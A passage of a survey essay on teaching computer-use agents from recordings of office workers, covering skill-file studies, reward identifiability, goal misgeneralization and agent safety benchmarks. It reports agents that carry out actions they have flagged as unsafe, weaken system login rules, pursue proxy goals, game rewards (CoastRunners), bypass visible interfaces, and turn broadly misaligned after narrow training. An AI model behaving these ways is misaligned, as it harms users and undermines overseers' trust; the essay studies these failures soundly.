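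In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) tested a model's reasoning by checking whether it could predict what someone would do next. They used a month of phone screenshots from each of 20 people. Their system, LongNAP, writes a thought about what the person is doing, uses it to look up relevant thoughts from earlier in the month, and then revises the thought. It then predicts the person's next eight actions. During training, its reward was higher the more closely its prediction resembled what the person did next.

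Gemini 3.0 Flash judged the resemblance on a scale from 0 to 1. LongNAP averaged 0.38, while a model fine-tuned directly on the same people's actions averaged 0.21. About 17 percent of LongNAP's predictions reached 0.5, the level at which most of the actions match, and this rose to 26 percent for the tenth of cases where it was most confident. Two of the researchers also compared 300 pairs of predictions by hand and preferred LongNAP's in 79 percent of the pairs that included one. Phone use is much less predictable than claims processing, so the low percentages are weak evidence of how well such a system would predict the clerk.

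LongNAP's thoughts are tested more strictly than OpenCUA's, because the model has to write them before it is shown what the person did. A thought that misjudges the person will tend to lead to bad predictions and a lower reward. But Shaikh and colleagues rewarded only the predictions. If one thought is that the clerk will refuse a bill because it is over the limit, and another is that she will refuse it because the hotel is ten minutes from the traveler's house, both get the same reward when she clicks "Refuse".

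## Do agents work better after watching people do the task?

If watching the clerk improves an agent's work, the agent may not need to know her real reasons. Several research groups have tested whether watching helps. Most had a language model turn recordings into a skill file, a set of written instructions that an agent reads when it does a similar task. This leaves the agent's weights unchanged, so it is not behavior cloning, and a single good recording may be enough to produce the file.

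### From a recording to a skill file

The most thorough of these tests is *Work2Skill* (2026), which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and several partners published in October. They recorded people completing 350 tasks, about 8.5 hours of work. Of these, 286 came from OSWorld-Verified and 64 from MyPCBench, a benchmark of personal office work and everyday errands, such as booking a flight, moving a card on a project board, or getting a half-finished tax return ready to submit. Most recordings are short, averaging one to two minutes and a little over 30 actions.

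The recorder captured much the same material as OpenCUA's tool, including the names of buttons and fields where the software made them available. It also saved still images from around the time of each action.

The model that writes the skill file gets this material along with the original instruction. It looks up what it needs rather than taking in the whole recording at once. If the log contains an unclear click, for example, the model can open the image from that moment to identify the button, then a later video frame to see what the click did. It drafts the instructions, checks anything unclear against the recording, and revises.

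The researchers told the model to replace the details of the recorded case with general descriptions, so that a click on a certain date becomes an instruction to choose the date the user wants. They also told it to keep any selection rules, calculations and required order of steps, and to explain how to check that the work is complete. The model never tests its instructions. The software checks their format and whether the model opened the right files, so a skill file can pass and still be wrong.

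The agent then receives the finished text as advice when it attempts the task, but it has no access to the recording.

### Results for four models

The researchers tested four models with and without skill files. In the main comparison, each model wrote the files it later used. The table shows average scores out of 100, including partial credit.

| Model | MyPCBench | Altered MyPCBench tasks | OSWorld-Verified subset |
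|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.7 → 85.3 | 73.5 → 81.8 | 74.5 → 82.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.5 → 86.2 | 83.3 → 87.2 | 79.2 → 82.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.4 → 44.6 | 42.9 → 51.6 | 32.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.3 → 34.1 | 27.8 → 36.3 | 27.5 → 33.4 |

All four models improved, by 4.67 to 10.54 points on MyPCBench and by 3.11 to 7.50 points on the OSWorld tasks. Opus 4.8 scored highest without help and gained the least on all three sets of tasks, so newer models may gain even less.

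On the original tasks, each skill file came from a recording of someone successfully completing the same task. Even with these files, GPT-5.5 fully completed only 31 of the 64 MyPCBench tasks, up from 15 without them.

The altered tasks are a better test of whether the agents learned something general. The researchers wrote a variation of each MyPCBench task and reused the old skill file. For example, they changed a task to book a Friday evening flight to New York with a seat on the left into one to book a Tuesday morning flight to Philadelphia with a seat on the right. The agents gained 3.93 to 8.64 points on these variations, so they can't just have been repeating a recorded solution, but GPT-5.5's advantage in fully completed tasks shrank from 16 tasks to 6. Each variation used the same application as the original, so the results don't show whether a recording made in one company's expense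 system would help an agent in another's.

*Work2Skill* also compared its method with two earlier ways of turning the same recordings into text, ShowUI-Aloha and Demo2Tutorial. These helped less and sometimes lowered the score. Opus 4.8, for instance, did slightly worse on MyPCBench with ShowUI-Aloha's text than with no text. The comparison may be a little unfair, because the researchers removed the images from Demo2Tutorial's tutorials and the written reasoning from ShowUI-Aloha's steps. Still, it suggests that a good demonstration helps an agent little if the instructions drawn from it are poor.

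How much skill files help depends largely on the model that writes them. GPT-5.5's files raised the score of the small Qwen3.5-9B by 12.39 points, while Qwen3.5-9B's files raised GPT-5.5's score by only 1.08. Both models worked from the same recordings, so GPT-5.5 either extracted more information from them or added more from its own training.

The researchers could have separated these explanations by having GPT-5.5 write instructions from the task description alone, but they did not report such a test. They did test removing the still images, the interface labels or the key logs, which lowered GPT-5.5's score on MyPCBench by between 5.02 and 10.63 points. Removing the still images lowered it the most, to 74.6, about the same as with no skill file. Writing out instructions is therefore not enough to produce the gain. But the model still had the video, which showed the same screens, so either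 it used the video poorly or scores vary a good deal from one run to the next.

### Booking a table for ten

In the researchers' main example, a user wants a table for ten at a restaurant called Cotogna next Friday, for an after-party. In case Cotogna is full, the agent should look up three other restaurants nearby and save the top two as favorites before confirming the booking with a note about the party.

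With instructions from either of the earlier methods, GPT-5.5 booked the table correctly but didn't finish the work on the other restaurants, and it scored 55 out of 100. With the *Work2Skill* file, it met all eight requirements and scored 100. The file includes a warning that the search form may reset to its default date and party size, so the agent should check them again. It also includes instructions not to count Cotogna as an alternative to itself, and to save the favorites before confirming the booking.

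The warning about the search form is the kind of thing people learn by using a website. The other two instructions follow from the user's request, so a careful reader could have written them without seeing the recording.

The skill file also gives the agent fixed rules for two choices that call for some judgment. The user gave no time, so the agent keeps the booking site's default, though a colleague would probably ask when the main event ends. For the "top two" restaurants, the agent takes the first two suitable results in the site's ranking, whereas a colleague might wonder which places would welcome ten noisy guests. None of the eight requirements covers either question, so the agent was not penalized for ignoring them.

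The recordings were also tidier than a real office log. The researchers assigned each task, left out tasks that nobody could complete, and discarded recordings that ended with the wrong result. *Work2Skill* provides good evidence that an agent can learn a procedure from a clean recording of it, but little evidence about whether an agent can learn from a recording of an ordinary working day.

### Finding the way through unfamiliar software

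Other studies give a better idea of why recordings help. In *SCUBA*, Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 300 tasks in Salesforce, which companies use to manage sales and customer service. They based the tasks on interviews with administrators, sales staff and service staff. Some agents also received short plans that GPT-5 had written from recordings of people doing the same or similar tasks.

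With these plans, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate when operating a desktop rose from 27.0 to 47.7 percent. GPT-5's rate when working through a browser rose only from 51.3 to 53.9 percent. Both models date from 2025. The percentages with plans are more consistent with a total of 260 tasks than 300, so the runs with and without plans may not cover quite the same tasks. Plans from similar tasks seemed to work nearly as well as plans from the same task. Claude succeeded 48 percent of the time when one of its plans came from the task it was doing, and 47 percent when none did.

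Dai and colleagues also found that the desktop agents failed mainly because they planned poorly and clicked in the wrong place. The plans helped with the poor planning, but the misclicks remained. In one case, an agent clicked on the word "Add" instead of the arrow button beneath it, then carried on as if the click had worked.

Agents can also pick up people's detours from recordings. One agent opened the Reports page by clicking its tab when it had no plan, but searched for the page through a menu when it had a plan based on a recording. It took the longer route because the person in the recording had learned it from a Salesforce tutorial.

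"Planning" in these tasks mostly means knowing which pages to visit and in what order. As in OSWorld, the instructions already specify the outcome, such as a new queue with a certain name, e-mail address and members. The interviews make the tasks realistic, but somebody has made the business decision before the agent starts.

A recording may add nothing if an agent already knows how to do the task. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 85 tasks in Google Slides. On the 42 tasks with precise instructions, demonstrations made no significant difference. On the 43 with vague instructions, the model passed 33 without a demonstration, 37 with a plain list of recorded steps, and 39 when the list grouped the steps under headings such as "Open text box tool".

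The paper's subtitle presents this as an advantage of grouping, but a difference of two tasks is weak evidence. The gain from 33 to 39 is more convincing, because every task that passed without a demonstration also passed with the grouped one. All six tasks that improved were matters of technique, such as adding a blank slide at the end or changing the font on every slide.

In *OmegaUse-SOP*, Xiao, An and colleagues (2026) worked with a Chinese power engineering company to test three models on five tasks in PVsyst, a program for designing solar power plants. Without help, the models completed one, two and three of the tasks. With instructions made from a recording, all three completed all five. Each result is the best of three attempts, however. An expert also added rules to the instructions after seeing the models' mistakes in trials, so the recordings probably don't account for all of the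 improvement.

Xiao and colleagues added this step because they think professional work often depends on knowledge that screenshots and logs can't fully supply. But their two published examples of added rules are quite basic. One is to click the down arrow to make a number smaller. The other is to use the value the user asked for, such as a panel tilt of 35°, instead of the value in the recording. Choosing the right tilt for a site takes engineering judgment, but in this example the user has already chosen it.

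### Recording tools that anyone can use

Companies now sell the same idea as a product. With OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, a person performs a task on a Mac and Codex, OpenAI's agent, turns it into a reusable skill. The feature appeared on June 18, 2026, according to *Record and Replay* (2026), a post on a blog about Codex. The skill is a file that the user can read and edit, and its shared format lets other companies' agents use it too. Anthropic offers a similar feature in Claude, called "Record a skill".

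OpenAI recommends its tool for work that is repetitive, depends on the user's preferences, or "is easier to show than to describe in a prompt". The last criterion is close to Michie's reason for copying experts. OpenAI's examples include filing an expense, booking a parking space and downloading a regular report.

A skill file is well suited to filing an expense, because the traveler knows what she spent and only has to enter it correctly. It is much less suited to the clerk's decision whether to pay the claim, because a single recording can't show how much that decision depended on a circumstance such as a trade fair.

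### Operating software and deciding what to do

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation*, argue that agents that use websites already struggle mainly with decisions. They say agents can usually click and type well enough but don't know where to go or when they have finished, and that people reveal this knowledge through the paths they take. The researchers turned browsing records into short written skills, rather than training a model to copy those paths as the paper's title suggests.

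With these skills, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 210 of 258 tasks on a set of test websites, up from 156, and took about 27 percent fewer steps on average. On live websites it completed 104 of 152 tasks, up from 50. The live-website result is harder to interpret because the model that wrote the skills could use the benchmark's scoring criteria. The researchers tried to keep answers out of the skills, but a skill could still have directed the agent to whatever the evaluator would check.

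Jiang and colleagues' examples show what they mean by a decision. On GitLab, a website for programmers, an agent without a skill changed a plausible project setting when it should have edited a file. On a copy of the discussion site Reddit, an agent with a skill posted a question about housing in the forum for the right city. Getting these choices wrong ruins the task, but anyone who knows the website would make them correctly. Two experienced clerks, however, might disagree about a hotel bill even if both know the expense system perfectly.

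Agents can also still have trouble operating the software. In a smaller test on 30 desktop tasks, Jiang and colleagues' agent completed 11 without skills and 6 more with them. It failed the other 13 either way because of problems with things like dialog boxes, file pickers and selecting the right window.

Agents do better when they can ignore a skill that doesn't fit. When Jiang and colleagues made the agent follow its skills regardless of what it saw on the screen, its success rate on the test websites fell from 81.4 to 77.5 percent. The agent therefore needed some judgment about when the recorded procedure applied, and that judgment had to come from the model's earlier training.

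One MyPCBench task does call for judgment about the work itself. The user has a project board for an event called Diversity Day and wants the agent to move one card from "Todo" to "In Progress", choosing whichever is "the most sensible next step". A person who knew the project might choose the card with the earliest deadline, or the one that other people were waiting for. The scoring criteria cover whether the agent opened the right board, picked a card from the right column, and moved it, but not whether the choice was sensible. A random card from that column would therefore earn full marks. The altered version of the task omits the request for a sensible choice, and the agent only has to move exactly one card from one column to another.

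Xing and colleagues' test has a similar gap. They suggest that people can show what "professional" means to them even when they can't describe it, which is a good argument for demonstrations. But when the task was to make a slide look more professional, their evaluator accepted any reasonable change, so an agent would have received no extra credit for learning the demonstrator's taste. Claude passed all three times without a demonstration and only once in three tries with the plain list of steps.

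Researchers could fill this gap without much extra equipment. For the project board, several people who know the project could each choose a card without seeing the others' choices. If an agent with skill files picked their preferred card more often than an agent without them, it would have learned something about priorities from the recordings. Any disagreement among the people would limit how well any agent could do, so it would be useful to measure that too.

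Benchmarks of professional work have tended to test procedure because it is easier to score. Even SCUBA's troubleshooting questions, such as whether a user with a certain permission can delete records, have a single answer determined by the system's settings. Xiao and colleagues cite two other benchmarks, SOP-Bench and Workflow-GYM, as evidence that agents struggle with ambiguity, branching rules and professional software. Resolving an ambiguous instruction is closer to the kind of decision the clerk makes, but these agents skipped stages or lost track of the objective, and those more basic problems need to be fixed first.

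### What agents leave out

An agent can reach the right result while skipping much of what people do along the way. In *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared how people and agents did the same 30 computer tasks. Eight of the people were sighted, and eight were blind people who used screen readers. One agent worked from the ordinary screen and the other through a screen reader. The researchers labeled every action at several levels, including the individual click, the method it was part of (such as editing a file) and the overall goal.

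The ordinary agent's patterns of clicks and key presses scored 42.8 out of 100 for similarity to those of the sighted people, whose patterns scored 86.2 when compared with one another. Its methods scored 73.5 for similarity to the people's, which scored 76.8 when compared with one another. The agent ended with the same final goal as most people in 96.7 percent of its attempts. By this measure, agents differ from people mainly in how they use the mouse and keyboard, and much less in how they approach a task.

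The remaining difference may matter more in an office. The agents corrected and recovered from problems less, and they often left out side goals such as looking for help or closing extra windows. The sighted people pursued 86 distinct goals and the ordinary agent only 45, though this exaggerates the gap because eight people will show more variety than one agent. The missing behavior would not all be desirable, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes has less to correct.

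The claims clerk's most important decision about a bill is often to call her manager for help. An agent that goes straight to "Approve" will look efficient but may approve bills it shouldn't. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues did not test whether recordings of people would make agents ask for help more often, but the usual way of writing skill files may work against it. *Work2Skill* instructs the model to leave out retries and idle periods unless they teach the agent how to recover from a problem, and Jiang and colleagues filter out idle waits and repeated attempts. These rules would probably remove the deleted refusal and the pause for the phone call from the clerk's work on the hotel bill, leaving only the approval.

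## What goals does an agent pick up from the workers it copies?

The claims clerk approves hotel bills for a purpose, such as paying colleagues what the company owes them. An agent trained on her approvals may learn that purpose, a different one, or none. In each case, it can look as if it has inherited her goal.

The agent may copy behavior that served a worker's goal without adopting the goal. Suppose a clerk types the client's name into every claim because the tax office may ask for it. An agent that copies her will type it too, as comparing its entries with hers would show. It will probably keep typing the name after the tax rule changes, because nothing in the recordings connects the name to the rule.

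The agent may instead have learned an aim that guides its choices in new situations. The best evidence would be a change of method when the usual one stops working. If an update removed the client field from the form, an agent that aimed to satisfy the tax office would put the client's name somewhere else, such as the comment box.

Or someone may have put the goal in the instruction, as in "clear these claims by noon". The company can test for this by changing the instruction and seeing whether the agent's behavior changes.

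### A clerk judged on speed

Suppose the company starts judging the clerk on how many claims she closes each day. Managers now attach their decisions to over-limit bills before the claims reach her, and the expense system sends back any decision that breaks a written rule, so a wrong click slows her down and leads to a complaint. She might be trying to pay valid claims, clear the queue, or avoid blame. All three goals lead to the same clicks, so a log of 10,000 such claims is equally consistent with each goal.

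A clerk receives a $180 hotel bill with a proper receipt, for a night when the traveler's calendar shows him on vacation. He may have stayed on after a client meeting, or he may be charging the company for a private trip. If the clerk wants to pay only valid claims, she will ask him and wait for an answer. If she wants to clear the queue, she will approve the bill, because the system will accept it. If she wants to avoid blame, she will forward it to a manager, whose name will then be on the decision.

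A behavior clone will probably approve the bill, even if the clerk would have stopped to ask about it, because the log contains thousands of approvals of bills under $200 with receipts. The agent may have picked up the clerk's aim of clearing the queue quickly, or it may approve such bills out of habit, with no aim at all. The company could test this by changing which action is quickest. If approving the bill took ten minutes of extra forms and forwarding it took one click, an agent that aimed to clear the queue would forward it, while an agent with only the habit would start on the forms.

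A proxy goal is one that fits the recorded behavior but differs from what the worker or employer wanted. For example, an agent could learn to clear the queue when the company wants valid claims paid.

### Why behavior doesn't identify a goal

Reinforcement learning looks for the behavior that earns the most of a chosen reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, instead tries to infer the reward from observed behavior.

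Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards fit a person who behaves optimally. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward she can expect if she takes action *a* in situation *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. A reward fits her behavior if, in every situation,

Q(s, her action) ≥ Q(s, any other action)

Many rewards pass this test. A reward of zero for everything always passes, because both sides are then zero. Under that reward, the clerk would be indifferent to what happens to the claims, so she would have no reason to act differently.

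Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, examined how much ambiguity would remain even with unlimited demonstrations. Some of it is harmless. Two rewards, R and R′, lead to the same best behavior if

R′ = R + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Here Φ gives each situation a value, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The clerk might get some satisfaction from moving a claim to "checked" and lose it when the claim moves on. These additions cancel out over time, so an agent that learned R′ instead of R would process the claims the same way.

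Other ambiguity about a worker's goals does no harm until the office changes. Suppose auditors check 10 percent of approved claims, and leaving a claim for a colleague is worth 0 to the clerk. If she wants to pay valid claims, approving one might be worth 1 to her whether or not it is audited. If she wants to avoid blame, approving it might be worth 2 if it isn't audited and −8 if it is, for an average of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1. Either goal leads her to approve the claim. If the company starts auditing half of approved claims, approval is still worth 1 under the first goal but 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 8 = −3 under the second, so a clerk who wants to avoid blame will leave the claim for a colleague.

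Skalse and colleagues prove that such differences can be arbitrarily large. When an action's consequences change, we can pick any value for that action and find a reward that fits the old behavior perfectly but gives the action that value under the new conditions. The proof applies to rewards that depend on what happens after the action, as blame does.

These results assume that the person pursues her goal well, or at least makes mistakes of a known kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by a goal R and a planner p, which is whatever turns her goal into behavior, including her biases and mistakes. An explanation fits the observed behavior π if

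p(R) = π

The clerk might want valid claims paid and be good at getting them paid, or she might want them refused and be so bad at it that she always does the opposite. She would make the same clicks either way, in every office and at any audit rate, so watching her in more situations can't show which explanation is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't solve this problem. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of a program that describes them, so the absurd explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Other absurd explanations, such as that the clerk values making exactly the clicks she makes, are probably even simpler.

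Nobody would believe these explanations of a real clerk's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what mistakes they make, and that watching behavior cannot supply these "normative assumptions". A pretrained language model has probably absorbed many of them from text in which people explain and criticize each other's behavior. Those assumptions should rule out the explanation that a clerk secretly wants valid claims refused. They help much less in determining whether the clerk wants to clear the queue or avoid blame, because both motives are ordinary.

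### Evidence that would separate the goals

Recordings made under different conditions can help distinguish between ordinary motives. Skalse and colleagues' results suggest that combining data from several environments reduces the ambiguity. The company could compare the clerk's work before and after it introduced the speed target, or between weeks with few audits and weeks with many. If she questions odd bills only when auditors are visiting, she is more likely to be avoiding blame. Someone would have to add the audit dates to the data, because her screen may not show them.

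An expert's mistakes can also be informative. If the clerk errs more often when she values two options almost equally, the frequency of each error shows how much worse she considers that option. Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations with this pattern narrow down the reward more than perfect ones do. But a tired or rushed clerk makes other kinds of mistakes, and a method based on this pattern would wrongly count them as preferences.

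The company can also add cases like the vacation bill, where the goals lead to different actions. Video game experiments suggest that a few such cases can make a large difference.

### Wrong goals in games

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known of these experiments. An agent played CoinRun, a game in which it had to avoid obstacles to reach a coin, and was rewarded only for reaching it. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels made the agent ignore it much less often.

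Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not. To distinguish it from incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's behavior in the new setting: that it is pursuing some goal, or that it is following fixed responses. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent earns little reward and the first explanation fits better. A company could use the same comparison to decide whether its agent aims to clear the queue or just has a habit of approving small bills.

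Another of their experiments is closer to the clerk's situation. An agent collected keys and used them to open chests, but earned a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it could use only half of them. Similarly, closing claims quickly is useful only if the decisions are right.

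*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that greater competence can make this problem worse, because an agent that plans better will pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

The agents in these games learned from rewards, so the experiments don't show what an agent would learn by copying people. In one case from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent did learn to copy, but again through reward. It had to visit several places in the right order, and during training a partner program sometimes showed it the way. The agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers supplied a partner that visited the places in the worst possible order, the agent still followed it and did far worse than if it had moved at random, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving.

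Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such agents have consistent preferences at all. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain shape and color in a maze, and most of them then trained on a second object. Afterwards they placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which one it reached first. They then gave every object a score A for each agent, so that

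probability of choosing object 1 over object 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(A₁ − A₂))

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs about 90 percent of the time. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even between objects that had never appeared together in training. A company could test its own agent similarly, using claims that force it to choose between speed and accuracy, accuracy and avoiding blame, or avoiding blame and speed.

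Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal didn't share. If this holds for computer-use agents, a proxy goal picked up from recordings could survive later reward training. But they studied small networks in simple mazes, and both stages used rewards.

With a simulator, developers can search systematically for cases that reveal which goal an agent has learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes training an agent more often in situations where it falls furthest short of the best possible result. An agent that runs past coins falls far short in levels where the coin isn't in its usual place, so it gets more of those levels. In simple grid worlds, such methods prevented proxy goals better than random variation did, though they didn't always produce the ideal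 behavior. To use them, an expenses office would first need a way to measure how far each decision fell short.

### Following the instruction too far

An agent can also cause harm by pursuing the goal in its instruction when it should stop. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, call this blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe, or appropriate in context. They wrote 90 computer tasks to test for it. In some, the harm becomes apparent only during the work, such as when a user wants to share meeting notes that turn out to contain private remarks. In others, the request is missing something important or is contradictory, such as turning off the firewall to improve security.

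The researchers tested nine models and had another model judge whether each agent intended the undesired action and whether the agent completed it. The table shows five of the nine.

| Model | Intended the action | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% |
| OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview | 73.3% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |
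| Average of all nine | 80.8% | 41.3% |

Qwen2.5-7B did less damage mainly because it was less capable. The high rates don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work, because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced this behavior.

The agents sometimes recognized the problem and carried on anyway. One wrote that a file setting was insecure, recommended a safer one, and then applied the insecure setting. Others called an action unsafe, then justified it by saying the user had requested it. Telling agents to pause and reflect before each step reduced the rate of bad intentions from 63.3 to 21.1 percent for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4 to 44.4 percent for GPT-4.1.

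The study provides good evidence about goals that come from instructions, but little about copying people. It compared existing models, which differ in many ways, and the models specially trained in computer use did better than the general-purpose ones.

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* that the problem is hard to avoid because no instruction can list everything the user wants and doesn't want, so it is an imperfect proxy for the user's intent. In one of their examples, an agent that had to create an account with limited access weakened the login rules for the whole computer in the process. They searched for such failures by repeatedly rewording harmless tasks, and found them with Claude 4.5 Haiku in up to 72.5 percent of operating system scenarios. Because they were searching for failures, this figure overstates how often they would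 occur in practice.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 harmless-sounding tasks in which the danger lies in the surroundings, such as a fake login page, or in the result. A task counted as harmful if the agent did something harmful in any of three attempts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so on 73.0 percent of the tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus on 48.0 percent. The OpenCUA models, which had learned largely from human recordings, never explicitly refused a task, and they caused harm on about 98 or 99 percent.

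Imitation may not fully explain that failure. OpenCUA's annotators had no reason to demonstrate refusing a task, but EvoCUA-32B, which learned from artificially generated tasks and reinforcement learning, did just as badly. *SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also notes that nobody can complete these tasks safely, so an agent that simply finishes its work will always fail.

Chen and colleagues tested a more recent agent on a set of tasks from Jones and colleagues' study and found that it acted unsafely 30.2 percent of the time. The rate fell to 17.2 percent when a second system inspected the computer afterwards, described any harm, and had the agent start over. An office usually can't retry a payment this way, because it can't reset its computers and bank account.

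The clearest evidence about demonstrations comes from *Beyond Task Completion*, in which Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on three kinds of recordings: ordinary tasks, tasks in which the agent avoided a hazard and still finished, and tasks that the agent refused. Only 81 of the 2,740 recordings were refusals. The table shows how the mixture affected the agent's success on OSWorld and how often it avoided harm on Ding and colleagues' tasks.

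| Training | OSWorld tasks completed | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and avoided hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three, then reward training | 54.2% | 64.3% |

Leaving out the 81 refusals reduced the safety score in the last column from 66.3 to 13.0 percent. The score counts a task as safe even if the agent avoided harm by accident, but the drop is too large for accidents to explain. When Kang and colleagues replaced the examples of avoided hazards with more refusals, the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks, so it needed examples of when to continue as well as when to stop.

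An AI model produced most of these demonstrations, but the lesson probably applies to recordings of people too. An office log may contain few such refusals. The clerk rejects bills as part of her job, but refusing a task would mean, for example, telling a manager that she won't change the date on a receipt, and she would probably do that in person. Unless somebody adds such cases to the training data, an agent could learn how she handles thousands of claims without learning what she would refuse to do.

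### Narrow training with broad effects

Copying one task can also change an agent's behavior on unrelated tasks. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the model in that study gave harmful answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a broader set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the harmful answers to unrelated questions largely disappeared.

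Other narrow training data can have a similar effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial material raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varies from question to question.

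One explanation is that the model treats the examples as evidence about whoever produced them. Someone who knowingly writes dangerous code may be careless or malicious in other ways, so the model learns to imitate that kind of person in general, not just the coding habit. The security course would remove the effect because a teacher has a good reason to write dangerous code.

The persona paper tested this explanation by looking for a pattern in a model's internal activity that might represent such a character. When the researchers blocked the pattern during training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. When they added it to a model without the bad training, misaligned answers rose to as much as 45.4 percent. These results strongly support the explanation in one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as unsettled and cites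 evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

The models in this research learned by imitating examples, but none of the examples were recordings of office staff. If the explanation is right, training an agent on the log of a clerk who approves doubtful bills to meet her target might make it careless about contracts too, while training it on a conscientious clerk's log might make it more careful in general. But the effect could be weak, because a hurried approval and a careful one often look the same on the screen.

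### AI-written work in the recordings

Office recordings now also contain AI-written work. The clerk might ask an AI assistant to draft the comment on a refused claim, then paste it in unchanged. An agent trained on her log would partly copy that assistant.

Subliminal learning suggests that such text could pass on more than its visible content. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments, in which researchers told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on those numbers, which never mentioned cats, and the second model sometimes developed the same obsession.

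The effect passes from one model to another, and in the original experiments it disappeared when the two had started from different base models. The clerk shares no base model with the agent, so the effect doesn't show that her private motives can pass to the agent through her clicks. The risk is greater if an office's assistant and the agent in training come from the same model, and reviewers who read the comments would see nothing unusual.

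Even then, the effect may depend on the training method. The 2026 paper attributes it, in its title, to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it trains a small set of added weights instead of changing the whole model. No one seems to have tested whether a trait would survive in a log that mixes AI-written comments with a clerk's own decisions.

A more ordinary problem can occur even if nothing is hidden. If the clerk accepts the assistant's suggestions without reading them, the log records the assistant's judgment as hers, and the agent will copy any mistakes the assistant makes.

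### Imitation compared with reward

Imitation can pass on bad habits and leave goals uncertain, but it may still be safer than training on reward. A behavior clone takes each action about as often as the clerk did in similar situations, so it should rarely do something no clerk would do. Reward training reinforces whatever scores highest, including actions nobody has thought of.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite an agent trained to score points in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. It never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score more by crashing around in circles. If a company rewarded an agent for closing claims, the agent could close 360 an hour by approving every claim at ten seconds each, but only three by checking them properly at 20 minutes each. The clerk faces similar pressure, but she knows that approving everything would be absurd, and her recordings reflect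 that.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes two ways that maximizing rewards can lead to the wrong goal. The reward may fail to capture what people want, as in the boat race, or the agent may learn a proxy goal even though the reward is correct, as in CoinRun. Imitation avoids the first problem because nobody has to write a reward, but the agent can still learn a proxy goal that fits the recorded actions.

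Current agents also use shortcuts that a clerk would be unlikely to use. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes extracted hidden information from applications, and that Opus 4.7 was considerably more likely to bypass the visible interface. These shortcuts are consistent with the argument for imitation, but the paper doesn't attribute them to reward training.

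Imitation helps most when the recorded people behave well and the new cases resemble the old ones. An agent that copies a clerk who approves doubtful bills to meet her target will approve them too, on a far larger scale.

Most developers combine the two methods, so it matters whether good habits learned from demonstrations survive later reward training. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, they largely did. Avoided harm fell by only two percentage points while task completion rose. But the training was fairly short, and the reward was based on automatic checks that the agent had done what the user asked. An agent rewarded for the number of claims it closes would have a much stronger incentive to stop asking about the vacation bill.

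## What do questions, corrections and results add to recordings?

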